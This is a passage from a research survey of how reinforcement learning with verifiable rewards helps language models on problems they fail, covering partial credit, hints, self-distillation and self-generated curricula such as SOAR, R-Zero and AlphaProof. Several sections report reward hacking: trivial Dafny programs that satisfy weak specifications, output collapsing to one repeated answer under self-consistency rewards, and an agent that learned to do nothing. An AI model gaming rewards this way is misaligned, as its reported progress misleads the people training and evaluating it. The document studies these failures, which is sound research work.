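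Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts on each of this family's 100 test puzzles. With 12,800 failures, we can be 95% confident that its average pass rate is below about 0.023%, a much tighter upper bound than 128 failures on a single problem would give. Ordinary GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress.

The researchers then went through two stages:

1. They rewarded each program for the fraction of test cases it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with the model still solving fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely.
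2. They switched to a reward for passing every test case. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

Sun and colleagues describe this jump as "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long flat stretch, and think the model discovered the key strategy at that moment. But steady progress can also look like a sudden jump. In the logistic picture, GRPO raises p very slowly while p is small. If there are enough rollouts for updates to stay close to their average, a model that starts at p = 0.0001 spends about 82% of the training time needed to reach p = 0.99 with p still below 0.01.

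However it happened, the change is hard to describe as making existing solutions more reliable, unless solutions that appear less than once in 4,000 attempts count as existing. But it depended on partial credit or a suitable substitute. Sun and colleagues also brought the model to nearly complete mastery by training it first on basic puzzles and then on a related family that involved recognizing colour patterns. The training failed when they replaced the colour-pattern family with one of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers. On a harder family, even partial credit left the rate of complete solutions at zero.

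Mazes are another example. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a model that reads images and text never solved mazes with at least five steps and two turns, even with 512 attempts. RLVR increased the path length it could handle from two steps to about six and raised its success rate on two-turn mazes to about 10%. The gains faded on mazes with at least eight steps and four turns.

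### When the solvable set has grown

In the overtraining study and Ring-Zero, the set of problems the model could solve grew without partial credit. Both rewarded only correct answers, though Ring-Zero also rewarded the right format. Both measured growth on broad mathematics tests, where the starting model could already solve many related problems. In DELTA, the model couldn't already solve problems related to the puzzles, and it learned them only after a warm-up. ProRL gave partial credit for code, puzzles and instruction following but not for mathematics or science, so its lasting puzzle gains don't show that pass/fail rewards would have been enough.

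Whether the set grows overall also depends on how many problems start outside it. The published counts allow gains and losses to be compared as rates.

| Trained model | Unsolved problems gained | Solved problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version (1.5 billion parameters) | 48 of 841 (5.7%) | 175 of 2,563 (6.8%) |
| OLMo-2, mathematics only (1 billion) | 83 of 682 (12.2%) | 104 of 865 (12.0%) |
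| Qwen2.5-Math, overtraining study (7 billion) | 38 of 265 (14.3%) | 152 of 711 (21.4%) |

The rates of gain and loss are close for the first two models, which Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested. The set of solved problems shrank mainly because the starting models had already solved most of the problems, so more could be lost than gained. On a test made up mostly of unsolved problems, the same rates would produce net growth. Sampling luck inflates both columns, and the rate of gain would probably be lower on harder problems. Even so, a net loss on standard benchmarks is weaker evidence of a fixed limit than it first appears.

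The length of training also matters. In the overtraining study, a version of REINFORCE that gives less weight to correct answers had a pass@256 of 77.9% on Minerva after 20 passes, compared with 80.9% for the starting model. Stopping after five passes halved that loss and kept most of the gain in pass@1. Training for longer makes more sense when the supply of problems changes. Tang and colleagues switched to harder problems after 2,800 steps, and their model continued to improve. They estimate that a model can solve about two thirds of naturally occurring mathematics problems in under 4,000 tokens, and found that training on so many easy problems wasted computing power and stalled learning. They conclude that training problems have to keep getting harder as the model improves.

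## The view that hard problems need outside help

Making training problems harder as the model improves works only while the model still solves some of them. Supporters of this view argue that when it solves none, the information it lacks has to come from outside the loop, from a person, a stronger model or a verifier that grades in more detail.

A little help can be enough. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a billion attempts. Raising the pass rate to one in ten multiplies it by 100 million, and picking one option out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of information. A sentence that names the right lemma can provide that much, but someone usually has to solve the problem before they can write that sentence.

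### Why more varied attempts were not enough

Qu and colleagues tested whether trying more varied approaches could replace outside help on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They first added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability more evenly over possible next tokens. The share of problems with no success in eight rollouts stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO, while the entropy grew out of control and the model never recovered.

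They also loosened GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, so that each success could raise the probability of a rare correct answer by more. Entropy rose again, but the model solved no more problems than before.

Finally, they rewarded pass@k directly. In theory this favours the hardest problems, but there were hardly any successes to learn from. When an attempt did succeed, the objective also gave some credit to the wrong attempts sampled with it, which weakened the training signal. Larger values of k lowered both pass@1 and the share of problems solved.

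Added randomness probably helps so little with long solutions because it disrupts steps that the model already gets right. If a solution needs 1,000 particular tokens and the model picks each with probability 0.99, it writes the whole solution about once in 23,000 attempts. If added randomness lowers that probability to 0.98, the model succeeds about once in 600 million attempts. The effect is less extreme on real problems, which have many acceptable solutions.

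### Showing the model the answer

A helper can supply as little as the final answer. Zelikman and colleagues used this kind of help, in a method they called rationalization, to restart STaR's basic loop after the model had stopped solving new problems. For each question the model failed, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model for reasoning that led to it. If the reasoning ended in that answer, they removed the hint and added the question and reasoning to the training data, as if the model had produced the reasoning unaided.

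Working backwards from an answer is often easier than finding it. One of their examples is the question of where people put grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model writes that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout, and that a cart fits best.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" also tests the method on adding numbers of up to five digits. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written working. Accuracy rose especially quickly with rationalization.

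Showing the model the answer weakens the check that STaR depends on. A correct answer is normally evidence of sound reasoning because a model rarely reaches one by accident. But a model that has seen the answer can attach it to almost any argument, so more bad reasoning passes the check.

Rationalization cannot help with a question whose answer nobody knows. It does not help with proof problems either, because the prompt already states the theorem and only the proof is missing.

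### Starting from part of a human solution

POPE, the method that Qu and colleagues developed, gives the model the opening of a human solution and leaves it to find the rest. The name stands for Privileged On-Policy Exploration. "Privileged" refers to information that the model has only during training, and "on-policy" means that it learns from its own attempts. The method works as follows:

1. Cut a human solution at several evenly spaced points.
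2. Find the shortest opening from which the model reaches the correct answer at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Add the opening to the problem, with an instruction to study it and continue from there.
4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the hard problems.

The model never trains on the human text itself. GRPO reinforces only the continuations that the model writes.

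Qu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why this helps even when the opening is absent. The model first learns to finish the solution from a favourable midpoint, so on the unguided problem it only has to reach a similar point. Reasoning models also often go back to restate and check earlier steps, so guided attempts give them practice on parts of the solution close to the start.

To test this explanation, the researchers told the model not to repeat or paraphrase anything in the opening. It then did better on guided problems and worse on unguided ones, as they had predicted.

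The table compares POPE with other ways of training on the same hard problems. HMMT is a student mathematics competition usually considered harder than AIME.

| Training on the hard problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| GRPO | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
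| Imitating openings plus the model's own correct endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
| Imitating full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |

POPE solved about 10% more of the hard problems than GRPO at pass@16. But GRPO without any guidance raised that figure from 7.4% to 32.9%, a much larger gain. The model had failed each of these problems 128 times in a row, which is compatible with a pass rate of up to about 2.3%. The untrained model succeeded in 0.6% of fresh attempts. Most of the problems were therefore very hard but not impossible, and rare successes were enough to start ordinary training.

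POPE achieved the best competition scores with 1,000 easier problems added to the mixture, reaching 62.0% on AIME 2025 and 40.5% on HMMT 2025 with one attempt. Training on the same mixture without guidance gave 61.9% and 37.0%, so the easier problems accounted for nearly all the improvement on AIME. Guidance helped more on HMMT, where it also raised pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4%.

*ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large production model, applies a similar idea but gradually withdraws the help. It attaches the first part of a worked chain of reasoning to a hard problem and shrinks that part during training:

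fraction shown = initial fraction × e^(−γ × t × initial pass rate).

Here t measures training time and γ sets how fast the help fades. The help fades fastest on problems with the highest initial pass rates. If the initial pass rate is zero, the exponent is zero and the help never fades, so under this schedule alone the model would never practice that problem unaided.

Neither method can be used unchanged on an unsolved problem, because nobody has a correct solution to cut. A mathematician could write the opening of a promising proof and let a proof checker mark the model's continuations. That might work, but the opening might also lead nowhere, and if the model kept failing, it would be unclear whether the opening or the model was at fault. Qu and colleagues add that the model lacks the necessary knowledge for some solved problems, so even a correct opening may not be enough.

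### Letting the model rewrite the solution

Training a model to imitate human solutions can go badly, as the last row of the table shows, though it seems simpler than building guided problems. Training closely on the human text made the model memorize it, and stopping earlier left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human one. Human solutions also tend to leave out the checking and false starts that a reasoning model relies on.

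In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this mismatch by having the model write its own version of the human solutions. They took olympiad problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved in fewer than 4 of 16 attempts, showed it part of the human solution, and asked it to reason from the beginning. They fine-tuned it on the correct solutions it wrote with and without this help, then ran reinforcement learning with 64 rollouts per problem.

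On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME, a harder set of 100 problems, this model's final scores were higher than those of a model that went straight to reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning only on unaided solutions sped up early progress but led to lower final scores than the guided version on all three tests, and on BeyondAIME the result was worse than with no fine-tuning at all. The unaided solutions made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, while the guided ones covered problems it had failed.

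The result seems to conflict with the fourth row of the POPE table, where fine-tuning on openings and correct endings did worse than plain GRPO. One likely reason is that those training examples still contained the human-written opening, whereas Wu and colleagues trained only on text the model had written. Both methods need a reference solution, so neither could start on an open problem.

### Hints that teach and hints that give the step away

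A hint can make a problem solvable without making the model better at it. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a model that has failed to simplify an expression might benefit from the advice to try factoring the left-hand side. If the hint instead states that x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3), the model can finish the problem without learning to factor.

HiLL trains a second model to write better hints. When the first model fails a problem in every rollout, the hint-writer receives the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution. It writes several hints, and the first model makes a group of attempts with each. The best hint's group then replaces the failed group in the GRPO update. Training penalizes hints that reveal the answer.

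To favour hints that teach, HiLL measures how much a correct solution depends on the hint. The "reliance" of a solution is the logarithm of its probability with the hint minus the logarithm of its probability without it. Averaged over correct hinted solutions, it equals

log(p_hint / p) + D,

where p_hint and p are the pass rates with and without the hint, and D measures how far the hint changes which correct solutions the model writes. D cannot be negative, so

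p ≥ p_hint × e^(−reliance).

For example, if the model solves half of its hinted attempts and the average reliance is 6, its unaided pass rate is at least 0.12%.

The inequality describes the model before the update and doesn't prove that training on the hinted attempts will raise p. It also implies that a hint must have high reliance if it makes a nearly impossible problem much easier. For example, lifting the pass rate from one in a million to one half requires an average reliance of at least 13.1. Among hints that help equally, though, those that lead to solutions the model might plausibly write alone score better on this measure. Xia and colleagues report that HiLL outperformed GRPO and earlier hint methods with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

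*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) uses hints to repair a larger model's attempts before a smaller model learns from them. A tutor model compares each attempt with a human solution. When the attempt stalls, the program deletes everything after the last useful paragraph and inserts a hint in the larger model's style. The weakest hint only names the next goal. If the attempt keeps stalling, the hints get stronger over five levels until the tutor carries out the missing step itself. For 200 tokens after each hint, the program blocks words such as "wait" and "but", because the larger model tended to use them to dismiss the hint.

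The process produced accepted solutions to 2,130 of 2,500 problems, 1,362 of them with at least one hint. On the other 370, the larger model ignored or contradicted every hint, including the strongest. Supplying the missing information is therefore not always enough, because the model may not use it.

Mahdavi and colleagues found that a small model trained on the repaired attempts scored 64.4% on AIME, compared with 60.6% for one trained on the unedited attempts. Its average score on olympiad proofs rose from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7. It still failed at most proofs, but 41 of 1,440 attempts earned at least 6 points, up from 20.

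Like HiLL, this method needs a reference solution, which it uses to decide which steps count as progress. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) instead reformulates the hard problems and moves to harder versions as the model learns. It reports that up to 18.9% of its hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods. The earlier methods were tested in different experiments, so the figures are not a controlled comparison. Reformulation could work for an unsolved problem only if a verifier could check answers to the new version without knowing the original answer.

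### A few demonstrations at the edge of ability

A stronger model can supply complete demonstrations, and may not need to supply many. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem. They picked 10 problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that seemed just beyond its ability. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's structured solutions to these 20, then ran GRPO on a wider set. They did this for three rounds, retesting the model on the problems each time.

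Across five models and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, which implies that the trained models failed 38 problems the starting models had solved.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the counts don't match the scores and the baselines look low. Cai and colleagues count 86 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct couldn't solve at the start, but their pass@256 scores imply 53. They also report that Qwen3-8B solved none of AIME 2024 with one attempt and 23.3% with 256. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 26.9% for the same model on the same competition with a single attempt, even with extended reasoning switched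 off. A tight limit on answer length or a strict answer format could explain the difference. If so, training may have made some of the 226 problems solvable by teaching the models to finish or format their answers.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations, since the curriculum differed from ordinary RLVR in its choice of problems too. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR had the higher pass@256 on two of the three tests.

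Demonstrations require a teacher that can solve the problem. A developer with a weak model can use solutions from a stronger one, but the developer of the strongest model can get them only from human experts, who have none for unsolved problems.

### A teacher that is the same model with the solution in view

Self-distillation is meant to turn a worked solution into detailed feedback without a stronger model. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher is a copy of the same model that also sees the solution. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher assigns probabilities to the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. A failed answer of 1,000 tokens therefore provides 1,000 pieces of feedback instead of a single reward of zero, so the method seems well suited to problems the student always fails.

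Two audits from autumn 2026 found that the solution contributes much less than this account suggests. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) confirmed that the teacher can use the solution. On problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in 12 attempts, none of four new attempts per problem succeeded without the solution, but 58.6% succeeded with it. However, across three model sizes, the teacher correctly flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the student's partial answers that already contained an error.

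The audits then removed the solution from the teacher's prompt. Qwen3 models can answer directly or after a long block of reasoning, and the largest gains came when a teacher in reasoning mode trained a student in direct mode. Adhinarta and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B students this way on three competitions:

| What the teacher saw | Student's average score in direct mode |
|---|---|
| No training | 19.3% |
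| The correct solution | 33.1% |
| The solution to a different problem | 33.2% |
| No solution | 44.6% |

Giving the teacher a wrong solution worked as well as giving it the right one, and giving it no solution worked best. Qiu and Agarwal found the same pattern on other tests, where students scored higher when the teacher did not have the solution, by 15.2 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. They suspect that some of the gain occurs because training makes reasoning-mode behaviour easier to bring out in direct mode, but they consider the mechanism unresolved.

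The student models also trained on problems they had failed in all 16 attempts. After about 16 passes, they succeeded in only 3.2% to 7.2% of their attempts in direct mode. In reasoning mode, the same models succeeded in 61.7% to 78.2%, so these problems were never entirely beyond their ability.

Adhinarta and colleagues also re-examined a coding version of the method called SDPO, in which the teacher sees a successful attempt and error messages. The original test used the same problems the models were trained on. On new problems, SDPO lowered the scores of three models by 0.5 to 9.9 points, while GRPO raised them by 2.6 to 4.9.

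The audits don't rule out every use of a solution. A variant called Purified OPSD tries to remove the part of the teacher's guidance that comes from having seen the solution. With both copies in reasoning mode, it raised scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points, whereas the standard method lowered them by 1.9 to 3.6. A teacher without a solution could also be used on open problems, but it can pass on only what the model already does in reasoning mode.

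### Credit for partial progress

More detailed marks are the only kind of help here that doesn't require anyone to have solved the problem. They give different scores to failures that would all get the same score under pass/fail marking. Suppose a theorem starts with three goals to prove, and four failed attempts leave three, two, two and one unproved. Pass/fail rewards are all zero. If each proved goal earns a point, the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and GRPO's advantages become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The model can then learn from the attempt that got furthest.

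Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, describe this in terms of variance. If the total reward is the final result O plus β times a score Φ for the steps along the way, its variance within a group is

Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ).

When every attempt fails, O is the same for all of them, so only β²Var(Φ) remains. The extra score therefore helps only if some attempts get further than others.

In Li and Shi's experiments, partial credit helped on algebra theorems in Lean. About 16 of the first 40 updates had no signal under pass/fail rewards, but every update had one when the model got credit for reducing the number of unproved goals. With this credit, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 90% success in an average of 4.4 rounds instead of 7.0. Both versions eventually reached 100%, apart from one pass/fail run in five that broke down, so partial credit sped up learning but didn't make new theorems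 solvable. On software repair, every early attempt failed all the hidden tests, and giving credit for passing more of them made no difference.

Penalties for bad steps are easier to supply, because a program can often detect a forbidden action even when it can't detect progress. On tasks that required typing commands into a computer, penalties cut harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt. The success rate stayed at around 10%, since learning to avoid destructive commands doesn't teach the model how to complete the task. When Li and Shi used penalties without any reward for success, the model learned to do nothing and its success rate fell to zero.

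Partial credit can also teach a model to earn that credit instead of solving the problem. Tan (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks whether code meets a formal specification. Code that compiled but failed verification earned part of the reward. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but this includes partial credit, so it overstates the share of programs that passed.

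Tan read a sample of the programs and found that many were very short. One task required only that the result be at least zero, so the model returned zero. Another specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. A pass/fail reward would have encouraged both shortcuts, because the programs met their specifications. Under the staged reward, the model also settled on templates that compiled reliably but did not pass verification.

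Tan then filtered a larger collection of tasks, removing those with weak or revealing specifications, which left about half. On these, the average reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. A later run used a larger model, allowed up to four attempts per task, and showed the model the verifier's error messages after each failure. The share of held-out tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan summarizes the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but that compares the smaller model's average reward after one attempt with the larger model's success rate within four.

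Error messages and partial credit are available for an unsolved problem whenever a program can check the steps, but they can stop being useful long before the model reaches a solution. Once every attempt compiles, credit for compiling no longer separates better attempts from worse ones. Counting unproved goals can also mislead, since a step may replace three manageable goals with one that is false. Researchers can check whether a scoring rule rewards steps that appear in real proofs if the theorem has already been proved, but not if it is still open, because nobody knows yet which steps its proof would need.

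## The view that a model can write its own intermediate problems

Sundaram and colleagues argue that a language model does not need to solve a hard problem to write easier ones that lead towards it, just as someone who cannot solve a hard calculus problem may still be able to write a good exercise on the chain rule. Pretraining exposes the model to vast numbers of easy and intermediate problems. If it can write similar ones and train on them, its pass rate on the hard problem may rise until it can learn from that problem through ordinary training. The loop would then supply its own curriculum without a human solution or a stronger model.

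A model can write any number of exercises, but most won't help it solve the problem it is stuck on. The difficulty is choosing the useful ones, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this.

### How SOAR rewards a teacher

Sundaram and colleagues presented the most direct test of this idea, called SOAR, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. SOAR starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a teacher and a student, and a set of real mathematics problems that this model failed in all 128 attempts. Each round goes as follows:

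1. The teacher writes 256 questions with answers, and the program divides them into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the student train on each set for ten short steps of reinforcement learning.
3. Every trained copy gives one greedy answer to each of 64 real hard problems.
4. The average gain in accuracy over the student's starting point becomes the reward for every question in the set.
5. The teacher's parameters change to make questions like those in the better sets more probable, and the student returns to its starting point.

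When the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, one of the students trained on the best set becomes the new starting point. The teacher then has to write questions that help this stronger student. It is never given the hard problems, and its only feedback is the reward.

That reward can be sparse too. On 64 problems, a gain of one percentage point is less than one extra correct answer, so SOAR averages over several students. If no set of questions helped the student with any hard problem, every set would earn about zero and the teacher would have nothing to learn from. SOAR therefore needs some hard problems that the student can start to solve after a little practice. It also needs the correct answers to those problems, but not worked solutions.

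### What the student gained

To test the questions, Sundaram and colleagues collected those that had led to a new starting point, between 128 and 256 per run. They trained fresh students on these questions and the hard problems, then tested the students on other problems that the original model had failed 128 times. MATH and HARP are collections of competition problems.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@32 | HARP, pass@32 |
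|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 0.5% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Plus questions from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 1.0% | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Plus SOAR's questions | 1.7% | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Plus 128 real MATH problems | 2.1% | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Plus the full MATH training set | 2.7% | 22.0% | 16.2% |

On MATH, SOAR's questions nearly doubled the number of test problems solved within 32 attempts, from about 35 to 68 of 360. They provided three quarters of the benefit of 6,750 real problems. On OlympiadBench, which SOAR had not used during training, they raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts from 6.9% to between 10.6% and 12.0%.

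The untrained model solved 7.5% of the MATH problems within 32 fresh attempts (first row), so these problems were not impossible for it. With groups of 32 rollouts, about one group in thirteen would contain a success. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have made some problems look harder than they were. SOAR turned a very weak training signal into a usable one, but the experiment does not show that it can create a signal where none exists. Even after SOAR, the student failed more than 98% of its individual attempts.

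The results also varied widely between runs. On MATH, the standard deviation of pass@32 was 5.3 points for SOAR's questions and 7.5 points for questions from the teacher rewarded for difficulty, so the 4.8-point difference in pass@32 between the two sets of questions is uncertain.

Sundaram and colleagues checked whether extra compute could explain SOAR's gain by training on the hard problems alone with groups of 128 rollouts instead of 32. MATH pass@32 reached only 12.4%. But this direct training still used less compute than SOAR. A SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or at least 1,500 GPU hours, while an ordinary student run took about 100 GPU hours, which quadrupling the rollouts would raise to perhaps 400.

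There is stronger evidence that writing problems and solving them are separate skills. After training, the teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, although its questions helped other copies solve them. Questions from an untrained teacher sometimes worked just as well, but less reliably. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that training sharpened the model's existing ability to write useful questions. This is compatible with the sharpening view of reinforcement learning, although the skill being sharpened is teaching rather than solving problems.

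### Useful questions with wrong answers

Many of SOAR's best questions came with wrong answers. Sundaram and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether each question was complete and solvable, and whether the teacher's answer was right.

| Source of the questions | Well posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Teacher rewarded for difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% |
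| Teacher trained with SOAR | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| SOAR's selected questions | 64.6% | 32.8% |

The teacher rewarded for difficulty wrote the most correct answers, yet its questions helped less than SOAR's. Sundaram and colleagues infer that clear structure matters more than a correct answer when a model is stuck. SOAR's training cut the share of ambiguous questions from 42% to 21%, while arithmetic errors became slightly more common.

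A question with a wrong answer may do limited harm because the student seldom gives that answer. If none of its attempts match, there are no successes to reinforce, and the question mostly wastes computing power. The student also earned a little credit for putting an answer in the required format, so it could learn something even from these questions.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of correctness. The questions from the teacher rewarded for difficulty were also much less varied, which could explain why they helped less. A cleaner test would correct the answers to SOAR's questions and train new students on each version.

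### Rewarding problems that are hard but solvable

SOAR takes a lot of compute because it trains student models to find out whether a set of questions helps. Earlier methods instead judged each new problem by the current model's success rate on it, which takes less compute.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves problems. Every problem involves a short program, an input and the output. The model must work out the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a stated output, or write the program from example inputs and outputs. Python runs each proposed program to check that it works and to obtain the correct output. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

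The solver makes several attempts at each problem, and p̂ is the share that succeed. The proposer's reward is

1 − p̂ if 0 < p̂ < 1, and 0 otherwise.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used two separately trained copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. No program can supply the correct answer to an arbitrary new question, so R-Zero treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If p̂ is the share of ten attempts that agree with that answer, the Challenger's reward is

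1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The Solver then trains only on questions for which between three and seven of the ten attempts agree.

| p̂ | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules resemble the p(1 − p) rule in giving nothing to a problem that the model always solves. But Absolute Zero's formula favours much harder problems than the usual description, "moderate difficulty", implies. For a problem with true pass rate p and n attempts, the expected reward is

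1 − p − (1 − p)^n.

This formula peaks at a pass rate of about 26% with 8 attempts and 11% with 32. Sundaram and colleagues used it with 32 attempts for their comparison teacher, so that teacher's target was a pass rate near 11%, although they describe it as about 50% in their online summary.

Both methods improved scores without any human-written problems. Absolute Zero raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it trained the model only on programs. Larger models gained more, with overall gains in programming and mathematics of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. On tasks like those in training, the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest appeared to have plateaued.

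R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6% to 49.9% and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 48.6% to 53.7%. With questions from an untrained Challenger, the two models reached 45.0% and 52.1%. Training the Challenger therefore accounted for most of the smaller model's gain but only about a third of the larger one's.

These scores are weak evidence about whether the models learned to solve problems they could not solve before. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) compared Absolute Zero models with their starting models at many values of k. The trained models did better with few attempts and the starting models did better with many, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues on ordinary RLVR. The trained models' deficit at large k was not statistically significant, so this kind of training may preserve the range of solvable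 problems better than ordinary RLVR does, but it showed no sign of extending that range.

### Difficulty is a poor measure of usefulness

Chae and colleagues also replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at a 50% success rate, like R-Zero's, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. A single change to one system doesn't show which target is best, but it is evidence against the idea that aiming for medium difficulty is enough to make self-written problems useful.

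A problem can be difficult for reasons that teach the model nothing. In R-Zero, an ambiguous question earns the maximum reward if the Solver's answers split evenly between two readings. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly objects that, for models learning to use tools, the Solver's uncertainty doesn't show whether a problem requires a tool or would improve the model's use of one. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses disagreement among several solvers, instead of one solver's uncertainty, to steer the generator towards harder questions.

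A proposer can also earn a high reward by writing the same sort of problem repeatedly. Sundaram and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of questions contains. Sets of 128 questions scored 34.9 when they came from the untrained teacher, 32.0 to 34.7 when they came from SOAR's teachers, and just 10.8 when they came from the teachers rewarded for difficulty. As the reward of the difficulty-rewarded teachers rose during training, their questions became less varied.

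Some of these narrow teachers still produced good students, but the students of one of the three made little or no progress on any test set. Students of different SOAR teachers progressed at similar rates. A SOAR teacher has less to gain from repetition, because a set of near-identical questions is unlikely to raise a student's score on varied real problems.

R-Zero's similarity penalty partly addresses the problem. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 45.8%. But the penalty compares wording, so it can miss two questions that test the same idea in different words.

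### When the model marks its own answers

R-Zero improved models at first, but after several rounds performance declined in every size of model that Huang and colleagues tested. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, while one with 4 billion improved for three rounds before its performance dropped sharply.

Unreliable marking is a likely cause. According to VentureBeat, the share of R-Zero's majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, as the questions got harder. The reward pushes the Challenger towards the questions on which a majority vote is least reliable. Suppose the Solver answers 12 in five of ten attempts and gives the correct answer, 15, in two. The question earns the Challenger the maximum reward, and the Solver then learns to answer 12 more often.

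*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) studied the marking separately by keeping human-written problems and discarding their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each problem 32 times and earned a reward for each attempt that matched its most common answer. At first, this worked nearly as well as training with the correct answers, and at its peak it roughly doubled the starting model's test score.

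On the DAPO problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept producing gradual gains. The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the reward. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Because the reward depends on agreement among the model's own answers, a model that always answers "1" earns the maximum reward without solving anything.

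The same thing happened on MATH after more than two passes through the data. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to detect when performance peaks. Stopping early preserves the gains but ends the loop, and the known answers bring back a little outside information.

Absolute Zero avoids this form of collapse because Python determines the correct answers. SOAR's teacher can write wrong answers, but its reward depends on real problems whose answers are known. Both methods have an external check that the model cannot pass merely by giving consistent answers.

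### Variants of a single theorem

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, is the best example of this approach working on very hard problems. DeepMind described it in *Nature* in 2025. When AlphaProof cannot prove a theorem, a language model writes many variants, such as special cases and generalizations. AlphaProof attempts these, Lean checks the proofs, and training on the accepted ones adapts the system to that theorem. It then tries the original theorem again. Sundaram and colleagues call the variants a "natural curriculum".

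At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It took up to three days on a problem, far longer than contestants get.

This design avoids two of the difficulties that limited R-Zero. A proof checker needs only a precise statement of the theorem, so nobody has to know a proof in advance, and the system does not rely on a majority vote that could be wrong. Lean will not accept a proof of a false variant. The variants are also likely to be relevant because they start from the target, whereas the proposers in Absolute Zero and R-Zero have no target.

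However, a checker does not measure whether a variant helps prove the general theorem. The system could prove thousands of easy special cases without getting closer to it. AlphaProof had also trained on millions of other mathematical statements before the competition, so its results do not show how much variants could help a weaker prover. The method suits open problems better than SOAR does, as long as someone can state the problems formally and the system can prove some of the variants.

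### Asking for a solution when a problem is out of reach

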